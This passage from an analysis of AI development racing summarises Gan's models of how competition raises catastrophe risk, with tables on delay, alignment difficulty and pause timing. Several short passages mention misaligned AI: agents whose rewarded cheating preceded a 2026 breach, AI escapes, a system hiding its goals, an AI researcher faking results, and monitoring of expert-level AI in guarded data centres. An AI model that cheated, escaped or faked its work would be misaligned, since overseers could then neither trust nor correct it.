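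Gan also has to assume when the danger occurs. At full speed, state hazard and step hazard each make up half of the total hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only three months to cross. The chance of catastrophe is about 29 percent in the first 15 months. If humans are still in control after that, they face a 65 percent chance of losing it in the last three months. Extra months help mainly because researchers learn more before that final period.

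### The value of a month

A month of delay adds both safety knowledge and state hazard. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when the takeoff period lasts one month longer:

V = H′(x)/τ(x)

Here x is the research share, H′(x) is how fast cumulative hazard rises with x, and τ(x) is how many months of delay the companies gain per unit cut in x.

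At racing speed, the extra learning lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. Allowing for rounding, the net effect is a fall of 0.083 (8.3 percent a month), which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

Each extra month of delay is worth less as development slows, because less danger remains to be removed. How far companies slow down therefore depends on the smallest benefit they will accept for another month's delay.

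### Why racing companies refuse months that a common rule accepts

In Gan's model, N companies compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the future value of all of them. Each company discounts the future at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. Gan sets the prize's share of the industry's total value, π, at one half, and the companies keep the rest whoever wins.

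Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against any one rival by exp(κ), where κ is the contest sensitivity, which Gan sets at 0.075. At that sensitivity, a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. OpenAI's roughly 25 days of training pauses in 2026 would have cut its odds against a rival by at most about 6 percent.

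Suppose that all the companies are level, and one of them considers finishing a month later.

1. Only its own systems become safer. They produce one Nth of the industry's hazard, so cumulative hazard falls by V/N.
2. The company waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it r.
3. Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N², which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

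V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three companies, this is 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 7.5 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

Under a common rule, all the companies finish a month later, so nobody loses ground in the contest. The whole reduction in hazard, V, counts in the decision, and the only cost is the extra month of waiting. The rule therefore accepts any month with

V ≥ r

or 0.25 percent. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high. If a month of delay were worth 5 percent, each company would refuse it, although to the three companies together it would be worth 20 times what it cost.

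### The size of the penalty

Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. The 18 months they take and the 75 percent risk they run follow from that choice. The model's contribution is its estimate of the risk under a common rule.

The rule's effect depends on how much delay it allows and how dangerous full speed is. Gan treats a 75 percent risk at full speed as the upper end of a range and also works through a case with 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

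| Risk under racing | Limit on delay | Research share under the rule | Takeoff period | Risk under the rule | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 69 points |
| 75% | 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 28 points |
| 25% | None | 0.72% | about 48 months | 4% | 21 points |
| 25% | 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | about 12% | about 13 points |

Gan does not report the last row or the 48 months, but both follow from the model's formulas.

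The 12-month limit represents the time a foreign rival might need to catch up, and most of the benefit in the first row comes from delays longer than 12 months.

Racing multiplies cumulative hazard by about 23 in the first row and 2.2 in the second. The forecasters' own estimates give similar factors, about 19 for Greenblatt and 2.7 for the AI Futures Project. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's numbers and Greenblatt gives the same 75 percent for his riskiest plan.

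The 28-point estimate also depends on companies holding the same research share throughout the takeoff period. A steady slowdown barely delays the early stages, whereas a pause at the start delays every stage by a full year. Gan fitted the safety yield so that a 12-month pause at the start, followed by development at full speed, would leave a 40 percent risk. In the same model, a year of delay can therefore produce a penalty of 35 points instead of 28.

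A companion paper by Gan shows how a company could carry out such a pause. The company's computing power would quadruple during the year, so it could then repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. If it put all the rest into safety research from the start, the risk would fall to 8 percent, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the racing model. However, customers would get nothing for two years. How companies use a year of delay can therefore affect the risk more than the delay itself does.

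### The contest and the shared danger

Racing companies go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The uncounted part is an externality. Gan removes each cause in turn to see how much of the 69 points it explains.

| What drives the companies | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
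| Contest and uncounted hazard | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91 percent. If Gan first makes each company count all of its own hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

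The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The racing hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), where 0.25 is the loss from waiting and 2.5 is the loss from falling behind in the contest. The factor of 3, which triples the contest's effect on the hurdle, is there because each company counts only a third of the danger. On its own, the contest adds 27 points to the risk under a common rule, and the uncounted danger adds 6. The other 36 points appear only when both are present, so any division of them is a matter of convention.

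The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. In the 25 percent case, the companies need a smaller prize to race at the assumed speed, and the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

Policies that weaken the contest could still remove much of the risk in the model. If κ were half as large, companies would put about 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 49 percent. Cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value would have almost the same effect as halving κ, which supports the case for sharing the winnings through something like a windfall clause. If κ were twice as large, companies would put all the computing power not reserved for safety into capability research, and the risk would rise to 81 percent.

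### More companies and shared findings

The racing hurdle rises with the number of companies, because each company takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and can win the prize from more rivals.

| Companies | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

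A fifth company changes nothing, because research is already at its maximum. The table also assumes that a race at a given speed is equally dangerous however many companies take part, so each company's systems become less dangerous when another company joins. Gan also tests a case where each company's hazard stays the same. Companies may then put less into research as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one company to five. This matches the usual result of the 2013 race model.

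Full publication has the opposite effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each company's research would also make everyone's systems more dangerous, so each would take into account the whole hazard of its own work. The hurdle would fall to r, and the companies would slow to the speed of the common rule without any limit on research.

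Real publication falls well short of this. Companies release findings late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish. The result also requires every company to take part, since a company that published alone would help its rivals and learn nothing in return. It is therefore best understood as an argument for an agreement on openness, which would need enforcing much as a limit on speed would.

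### Judgements built into the model

Both of Gan's risk targets are judgements that the forecasters offered only as illustrations. Gan applied their 40 percent figure to a 12-month pause, but the forecasters gave it for a system of risk assessments. If the pause left a risk above about 49 percent, no value of κ would make the companies in Gan's model race at the assumed speed.

The model also fails to reproduce the assumed race when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. If that risk is 10 percent, a month of delay at full speed is worth only 0.63 percent. Waiting costs and uncounted hazard justify refusing any month of delay worth less than 0.75 percent, so the companies would go faster than Gan assumes even if there were no prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so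 they should be lower than Gan's figure, but someone who puts the risk of even a full-speed race at 5 percent cannot use this calibration.

The length of the takeoff period matters less. When Gan varies the full-speed takeoff from 9 to 36 months, keeping the two risk targets and κ fixed, the gap between racing and the common rule stays between 62 and 71 points. The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period matters more. It might hold because AI systems that are still under control by then can help align their successors. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the risk at full speed rises from 75 to 96 percent if state hazard continues after takeoff at a quarter of its final level.

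Gan also assumes the racing speed, which company accounts can only partly check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. Capability research may therefore take more than the 50 percent that Gan assumes, although internal use covers other work as well. If the companies put 75 percent into research, the racing risk would be 79 percent and the penalty 73 points. At 25 percent, the figures would be 66 percent and 60 points. An error in the research share changes the penalty much less than an error in the full-speed risk.

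### Fixed safety effort

Gan had to fix the safety share at 5 percent because the model leaves out revenue from customers. If companies could choose the share, they would move the computing power that serves customers into safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model.

To test the assumption, Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent for every company. The racing companies respond by putting all the rest of their computing power into research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under the common rule, the risk is 4 percent with the same safety share. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks to about 50 percentage points, so requiring more safety research would help but would leave most of it.

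*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a single regulated company that moves computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff period. This lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability, though customers lose about two months of average service. About a third of the 69 points could therefore disappear without a slowdown if nobody responded by racing harder, but the racing companies in Gan's model do respond.

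### A rule that almost stops research

The 69-point penalty is the gap between racing and a rule that leaves capability research only 0.06 percent of computing power, about one eight-hundredth of its share in the race. Under that rule, the takeoff period still lasts only 69 months, because computing power keeps doubling and grows about 2,900-fold. Gan takes that growth as given, but companies that could barely use their chips for research might buy fewer, unless customers wanted the remaining computing power.

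Such a rule would be extremely hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to detect a company secretly putting just 1 percent of its computing power into capability research. That company would finish about 23 months before its rivals. With κ at 0.075, the head start would multiply its odds of beating each of them nearly sixfold.

Safety research could push capability past the limit even if no one cheats, because much of it also makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests a case in which each unit of safety computing advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The usual 5 percent safety share would then be equivalent to about 1 percent of extra capability research. In the racing model, this would shorten the takeoff period under the common rule from 69 to about 45 months and raise the risk from 6 to about 20 percent,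 making the penalty about 55 points.

The common rule is also not the best outcome for society, because it maximises only the companies' combined payoff. That payoff leaves out the benefits customers get from better AI, which would favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies, which would favour going slower.

### Companies that can react

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can react to one another, and a high shared hazard leads them to restrain themselves without a common rule. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds 2 percent a month. The racing companies in Gan's model face an average hazard of nearly 8 percent a month, and far more at the end.

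The two models therefore differ on the cases in which racing would be most dangerous. If the hazard were as high as Gan assumes and all the companies knew it, they might slow down before the final months, and the risk under racing would be well below 75 percent, making the penalty smaller. But companies in a real takeoff could disagree until very late about where the danger begins.

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. The published formula for arrival dates reproduces the reported takeoff periods of 30, 55 and 69 months. Gan's numerical tests support the racing outcomes but do not prove they are the only possible ones. Nobody has tested the hazard functions against evidence, because no such evidence exists.

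## How does the racing penalty depend on how hard alignment is?

Gan's racing companies run a high risk because they give safety researchers too few months before the most dangerous systems arrive. Nobody knows how many months would be enough, but we can work out how the racing penalty depends on that number.

### The time alignment needs

Suppose that alignment takes M months of research, and that a catastrophe happens if developers finish the takeoff period before that research is done. Racing gives researchers R months and coordinated development gives them C months, where C is larger. Under racing, the probability of catastrophe is the probability that M exceeds R. Under coordination, it is the probability that M exceeds C. Subtracting one from the other gives

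racing penalty = probability that M is more than R but no more than C

Developers succeed even in a race if alignment needs less time than racing allows, and they fail either way if it needs more time than coordination allows. The racing penalty is the probability that the time needed falls between these limits, where the extra months from coordination decide the outcome.

The table shows the racing penalty for three people with different beliefs about how hard alignment is. It assumes that a coordinated path adds 12 months, and that either alignment needs no extra time, it needs 12 extra months, or nobody can solve it within a decade.

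| | No extra time | 12 extra months | Over a decade | Risk under racing | Risk with 12 more months | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Undecided | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Pessimist | 10% | 20% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree greatly about the danger of AI, but their racing penalties differ by only 5 points. The undecided person has the most to gain from the delay. The delay removes three quarters of the optimist's risk but less than a quarter of the pessimist's.

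With only three possible answers, a delay of 11 months achieves nothing, and a delay of five years achieves no more than one of 12 months. Real beliefs are more spread out. Suppose someone's estimate of how long alignment will take follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of m months and about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within a factor of 2.7 of m. Suppose also that racing allows 18 months for alignment and coordination allows 30, as in the version of Gan's model that limits the delay to 12 months.

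The penalty is then largest, at only 20 points, when the median guess m is about 23 months. It falls to 8 points for a median guess of 6 months and 5 points for a guess of ten years. If coordination allows 69 months, as in Gan's model without a limit on delay, the largest possible penalty is 50 points, at a median guess of about 35 months. Someone this unsure how long alignment will take cannot consistently expect a single extra year to lower the risk by more than about 20 points.

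The argument assumes that researchers learn as much per month in a race as they do under coordination. If racing companies also spend less on safety and keep their findings secret, researchers might learn only as much in 18 months of racing as they would in 12 months of coordination. R would then be 12, and the penalty would be larger. The argument also leaves out the danger that builds up while everyone waits, which Gan's model includes.

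### Harder alignment in Gan's model

In the model, alignment is harder when the safety yield is lower. Gan computes outcomes for yields between 0.75 and 2 times the fitted value, without changing how dangerous the systems are without any safety research. The last two columns add a common rule that can delay the end of the takeoff period by up to 12 months. Gan reports results with this rule only for the fitted yield, but the other figures follow from the model's formulas.

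| Safety yield (fitted = 1) | Risk under racing | Risk under a rule with no delay limit | Penalty | Risk under a rule with a 12-month limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89% | 7.4% | 82 points | 67% | 22 points |
| 1 | 75% | 5.8% | 69 points | 47% | 28 points |
| 1.25 | 66% | 4.9% | 61 points | 31% | 35 points |
| 1.5 | 59% | 4.3% | 55 points | 20% | 39 points |
| 2 | 44% | 3.5% | 41 points | 9% | 35 points |

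When the rule has no limit on delay, the penalty keeps growing as alignment gets harder. The takeoff period lasts about 40 months when the yield is twice the fitted value, 69 months at the fitted value and about seven years at three quarters of it. This is consistent with the time-needed argument because the rule lengthens the delay as alignment gets harder, so C grows with M and alignment stays achievable.

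With a 12-month limit, C stays at 30 months and, as predicted, the penalty peaks at 39 percentage points when the yield is 1.5 and is smaller at higher and lower yields. Below the table's range, it shrinks toward zero. At half the fitted yield, developing at full speed carries a 94 percent risk and taking 12 months longer carries an 86 percent risk. At a quarter of the fitted yield, the risks are 98 and 97 percent.

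Easier alignment also reduces the penalty less than it otherwise would, because racing companies respond to better safety research by going faster. If the yield doubled and the companies kept half their computing power in capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 32 percent. But each month of delay would then remove less danger, so the companies would raise that share to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk would fall only to 44 percent. Across the higher yields in the table, this response cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety.

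These comparisons assume that harder alignment makes racing more dangerous. Two people could instead agree that racing carries a 75 percent risk and disagree only about how productive safety research is. Gan tests this case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* by rescaling the danger so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent. The tested policy limits capability research to a small share of computing power, reserves 25 percent for safety, and uses up a year of delay.

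| Safety yield (fitted = 1) | Reduction in risk from 75% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 35 points |
| 1 | 59 points |
| 1.5 | 68 points |

How dangerous someone thinks racing is therefore doesn't determine what penalty they should expect. The reductions are larger than those from the 12-month rule in the earlier table partly because this policy raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent. They also depend on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. If half of this knowledge were lost by the end of the takeoff period, the 59-point reduction would shrink to 47 points.

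### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government might want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will never fall more than a year behind the full-speed schedule, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether it could keep both promises. Gan sets the ceiling at a monthly hazard of 4.9 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

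The calculation has four steps:

1. If nobody had learned anything about safety, the strongest model in the takeoff period would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen within about 11 days on average. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To get below the ceiling, safety researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
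3. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if companies put all their computing power into safety research. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus 12 months of delay.

If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the 17.2 months would become 30. If it were any less productive, no policy could meet both promises. This is the same time-needed argument, with M = 17.2 months divided by the productivity of safety research and C = 30 months.

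Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because companies also need computing power to develop the stronger models. Gan shows that a policy described earlier, a year of pure safety research followed by a repeat of the full-speed path, keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard. The calculation above counts only the danger of having the strongest model, but a company still advancing at full speed faces about twice that danger and so needs to halve it one more time. Gan does not know whether any policy works between the two values.

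The 0.69 figure depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of that knowledge were lost as models improved, the same policy would require the productivity of safety research to be about 7 percent above the fitted value.

Gan also simulates companies that slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling and move the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity they meet the 12-month deadline, but at half of it they fall about 33 months behind, and at a quarter about 76 months. In either of those cases, a government would have to break its promise on the deadline or the ceiling. If it kept the deadline, it would have to accept much more danger, and the racing penalty would be small because the risk would be high with or without the race. If it kept the ceiling, a foreign rival could overtake its companies. A worldwide rule would remove the reason for the deadline,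 so the harder alignment is, the more it matters that the rule covers China.

A lower estimate of the danger does not avoid this problem. Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, tightening the ceiling in proportion, and gets the same 0.57 and 0.69. The original ceiling would be much easier to meet at these lower risks, but it would also require a much smaller proportional reduction in risk.

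Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would also make caution cheaper. A government that can rule out only productivities below 0.69 has to impose a policy that costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If it could rule out anything below the fitted value, the cheapest policy of this kind would cost 4.1 percent. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan notes that Dario Amodei considers safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, because today's models help with it. This is encouraging, but it does not establish whether productivity is above 0.57.

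### What published views imply

Few people who write about alignment say how many months it needs, but their arguments and forecasts imply rough answers.

Maxwell Tabarrok, the critic of Plan A who expects customer demand to keep companies investing in alignment, is among the optimists. In his view, alignment probably needs little or no more time than competing companies would give it, and the racing penalty is close to zero.

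A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues more cautiously that ordinary attempts to align early AGI systems could plausibly fail, but that existing methods can probably align them adequately, at least under ideal circumstances. Those methods include training on people's judgements of a model's answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. According to the post, success probably won't require deep breakthroughs.

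If that is right, the main danger is that developers apply known methods badly, and a fairly short delay could make a large difference. The optimist's beliefs in the first table would fit this view, with the racing penalty making up 15 points of a 20 percent risk. But the post's claim covers only early AGI systems. Someone could accept it and still think the much stronger systems at the end of the takeoff period, where Gan's model places most of the danger, will be hard to align.

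The AI Futures Project's worked example lies in the middle. It puts the risk at 75 percent under racing and 40 percent under American limits. If these differ only because of time, there is a 25 percent chance that alignment needs no more time than racing allows, a 35 percent chance that it needs more but the American lead provides enough, and a 40 percent chance that the American lead is too short. Kokotajlo estimates a risk of roughly 15 percent under Plan A, which would then mean that a decade of international restraint is enough in about 25 of those last 40 percentage points.

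Greenblatt's lowest risk estimate, 7 percent, assumes international cooperation that allows about ten years of safety work. His estimate for the riskiest plan is 75 percent. Because his plans differ in more than speed, these estimates imply that a decade would be enough to solve alignment in fewer than 68 of every 75 cases where the riskiest plan leads to catastrophe.

Nate Soares is pessimistic about any plan that relies on humans and AI systems solving alignment together within a decade or so. The pessimist's beliefs in the first table would fit his view, although he gives no such numbers. Those beliefs imply a racing penalty of 20 points if coordination means a delay rather than the shutdown he favours.

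| View | No extra time | Extra time is enough | Extra time is not enough | Extra time considered | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic post (illustrative) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 12 months | 15 points |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | 35% | 40% | What the American lead allows | 35 points |
| Greenblatt | 25% | 68% | 7% | About ten years | 68 points |
| Soares (illustrative) | 10% | 20% | 70% | Up to a decade | 20 points |

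The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt agree about how dangerous racing is. Their penalties differ by 33 points mainly because they consider different amounts of restraint, so the gap is weak evidence that they disagree about alignment. The Anthropic post and Soares disagree about alignment, but their implied penalties are close.

The evidence from 2026 has not settled which view is right. OpenAI has admitted that it cannot yet fully rely on its models having the intended goals during training, which counts against the idea that alignment needs no extra work. But the company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and an optimist can reasonably treat that as an ordinary fault that developers can find and correct in months. A pessimist can reply that investigators had thousands of messages from the agents in that breach to read,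 and that a more capable system hiding its goals would leave no such record. Resolving this disagreement would require evidence about faults that do not show up in a model's behaviour, for instance from tests in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who do not know about it can find it.

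## Does racing add more risk once AI does the research?

Racing can add risk both before and during takeoff, when AI systems take over AI research from humans. Most of the danger probably lies in takeoff itself, but developers can build much of the protection against it earlier. Whether racing does more harm before or during takeoff depends on how well early safety lessons apply to stronger systems, and on how much faster AI systems could learn new ones.

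### The case that the takeoff period matters most

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models an 18-month race in which research becomes 28 times as fast over the takeoff period. The hazard at full speed rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe would have a 70 percent chance of happening within a month. The last 3 months of the race cover half of the capability range and carry three quarters of the hazard. A one-month delay therefore holds back about 3 percent of the range early on and 17 percent near the end.

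A lead of a given length also becomes a much larger gap in capability as takeoff proceeds. By the model's formulas, a six-month lead equals about 10 percent of the range at the start of the takeoff period and about 70 percent when the leader finishes. Rivals may therefore fear falling behind most in the months when haste is most dangerous. The model's contest depends only on months of head start, so it leaves this fear out.

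Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding in time to an AI takeoff that lasted a year or two.

Better safety researchers also become available during takeoff. Kokotajlo's hope that a billion AI researchers could solve alignment in a few years applies only to a pause that begins once such systems exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 race model, makes a similar argument about AGI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes moderate safety progress before AGI, because researchers can study only its precursors. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months after AGI arrives, because researchers can then probe the real system and use it as an assistant. Progress stays fast for about another year, then returns to the pre-AGI rate before slowing further.

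Under these assumptions, the best policy is usually to pause for a few months or years just after AGI becomes available. In several scenarios it is also better to hurry beforehand, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom advises hurrying because he is considering what is best for people now alive, who keep dying of disease and old age while they wait, not because hurrying makes AI safer. He assumes that success would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, so launching immediately beats never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97 percent. In his model, a slower approach to AGI still lowers the risk, but by less per month than the pause that follows.

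Competition could also prevent that pause. Bostrom thinks competitive pressure largely determines when AGI arrives, while company leaders and governments may have more choice about what to do next. But if several companies reach AGI within months of one another, the leader would lose its lead by pausing for a year. Developers could then rush to AGI and continue without pausing.

### Why Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts

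AI 2040's Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, also puts its long pause in development late, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. This is roughly the end of the takeoff period in Gan's model.

According to Astral Codex Ten, expert level is about the highest at which people could still control AI systems they did not fully trust. The systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them, and human monitors would review anything suspicious. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Expert-level systems might also resemble today's closely enough for current alignment methods to work on them fairly well.

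The other reason is that AI researchers could work on alignment for stronger systems. The first task would be to make them trustworthy enough to do so, because a misaligned one could fake its results. If development stopped at today's level, the research would be left mostly to humans, and Kokotajlo doubts they could finish it within a decade.

That time is limited. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough. Rodriguez and Cox write that Plan A still allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. However, each extra year would give a secret project more time.

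### The case for the years before automation

A late pause has a cost that Bostrom's main model leaves out, because a dangerous system exists while researchers study it. Gan weighs this cost with a simple formula. For a company that pauses and then resumes its old path, the value of a short pause, per month, is

value = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead on the company's path, and w is the state hazard of the model it already has. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. As capability rises, A falls because less danger remains, and w rises because the existing model is more dangerous.

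The table applies the formula to a one-month pause in a full-speed takeoff with a 75 percent risk, assuming companies keep 5 percent of their computing power on safety research. The last column shows how productive safety research would have to be, compared with its usual rate, for a short pause to be worth as much as one at the start.

| When the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Monthly hazard while waiting (w) | Change in risk | Productivity needed to match a pause at the start |
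|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | −3.0 points | 1.0 times |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −0.9 points | 1.9 times |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.18 | +2.8 points | 5.3 times |

At the usual productivity, pausing does more harm than good from about month 16. Moving the computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause delays that point by less than a month.

The same reasoning applies to the time before the takeoff period, when w should be close to zero. At the rate assumed in the model, an extra year of safety research would lower the risk from 75 to 39 percent. But research may be less productive before anyone can study the systems that matter, as Bostrom assumes. If it were a quarter as productive, the extra year would lower the risk to 66 percent. Racing that brings the takeoff forward by a year would therefore raise the risk by 36 percentage points in the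 first case and 9 in the second.

### When a later pause is worth more

A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early lessons stop applying as systems change. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power from capabilities work to safety research. After the pause, the company follows the full-speed path a year late.

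| How safety research works | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, lessons last | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples, lessons last | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant productivity, half the lessons lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Productivity triples, half the lessons lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A company that waits to pause has less protection in the meantime and may have to pause with a more dangerous model, so waiting is worthwhile only if the later pause gives enough extra protection to outweigh these drawbacks. Tripling productivity is not enough by itself, and even both changes together gain only 3 points.

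A late pause also cannot undo the risk already taken. Even if a pause at month 15 removed all later risk, a full-speed race would already have run a 29 percent risk by then.

A ceiling on monthly hazard has the same problem. Three companies at full speed pass Gan's ceiling of 4.9 percent a month after about 13 months, so a pause that begins later comes too late to keep them under it. Under a looser ceiling of 15 percent, with tripled productivity and half the lessons lost, a 12-month pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, the company learns too little that still applies to the final models, and if it begins later, the company has already passed the ceiling.

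Plan A relies on a much larger rise in productivity than any of these cases. If a billion AI researchers could do useful safety work, their speed could easily justify a late pause, but the pause would be safe only if developers had approached it slowly. In Gan's model, the state hazard alone at the end of a full-speed takeoff is about 0.6 a month, or roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month of a pause. Plan A avoids this risk by raising capability gradually for years and building the guarded data centres first. It therefore gives little support to racing to expert-level AI and stopping there.

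### What early racing leaves behind

Early racing also affects which options remain when the takeoff begins. A verified agreement between the United States and China needs equipment to show each side what the other's data centres are doing. Astral Codex Ten says getting this equipment ready would take one to two years. An 18-month takeoff could be nearly over by then, so the work would have to start before AI automates research. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. That would take more time.

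Some people favour racing early so that the front runner can build a lead and use it to be more cautious later, but this works only if early speed increases the lead. If Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, as Kokotajlo argues, American racing would also speed up the Chinese companies that follow. Takeoff would then come sooner, perhaps with little increase in the lead.

Early racing can also shape developers' habits. OpenAI built much wider monitoring of its AI agents after the escapes of 2026, and a company that already has such a system will be better prepared when the hazard rises. Companies used to testing a model for a few days may find it harder to justify taking months later. Nobody has measured how long such habits last, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is a reason to doubt that good habits survive competition.

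### How close the takeoff is and how long it may last

In late 2026 the racing companies had not yet reached the takeoff period, but they were getting closer, judging by Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in February and OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These assessments concern what a model might be able to do, so they are weak evidence of how much research has sped up.

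According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI research would be fully automated at the end of 2028. If he is right, about two years remain to gain safety knowledge before the takeoff, which is barely enough time to develop the verification equipment.

Forecasts of the takeoff's length vary much more. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters see at least a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts several years. The 18 months in the worked example is at the slow end of the medians.

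Gan tests how the length changes the result. In every version, the risk is 75 percent if companies put half their computing power into capability research, but they may choose to race faster or slower than that.

| Takeoff with half of computing in research | Takeoff when companies race | Risk under racing | Risk under a common rule | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 10% | 67 points |
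| 12 months | 9 months | 79% | 8% | 71 points |
| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 6% | 69 points |
| 24 months | 26 months | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 4% | 62 points |

The penalty barely changes because the calculation adjusts the danger of the systems to keep the risk at 75 percent. The systems in the 36-month version have to be much more dangerous, since they produce the same risk even though safety researchers have twice as long to prepare.

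Suppose instead that the systems are as dangerous as in the 18-month version, but progress is slower and the takeoff lasts 36 months. By the model's formulas, the extra safety research would cut the risk to about 35 percent if companies still put half of their computing power into capability research. But companies would now gain less from each month of delay, so they would raise that share to 95 percent and finish in about 31 months with a 44 percent risk. A common rule would still produce a 69-month takeoff and a 6 percent risk, so the racing penalty would fall from 69 percentage points to just under 40. A slower takeoff therefore reduces the penalty substantially if it reflects slower progress, but hardly at all if the systems are also more dangerous.

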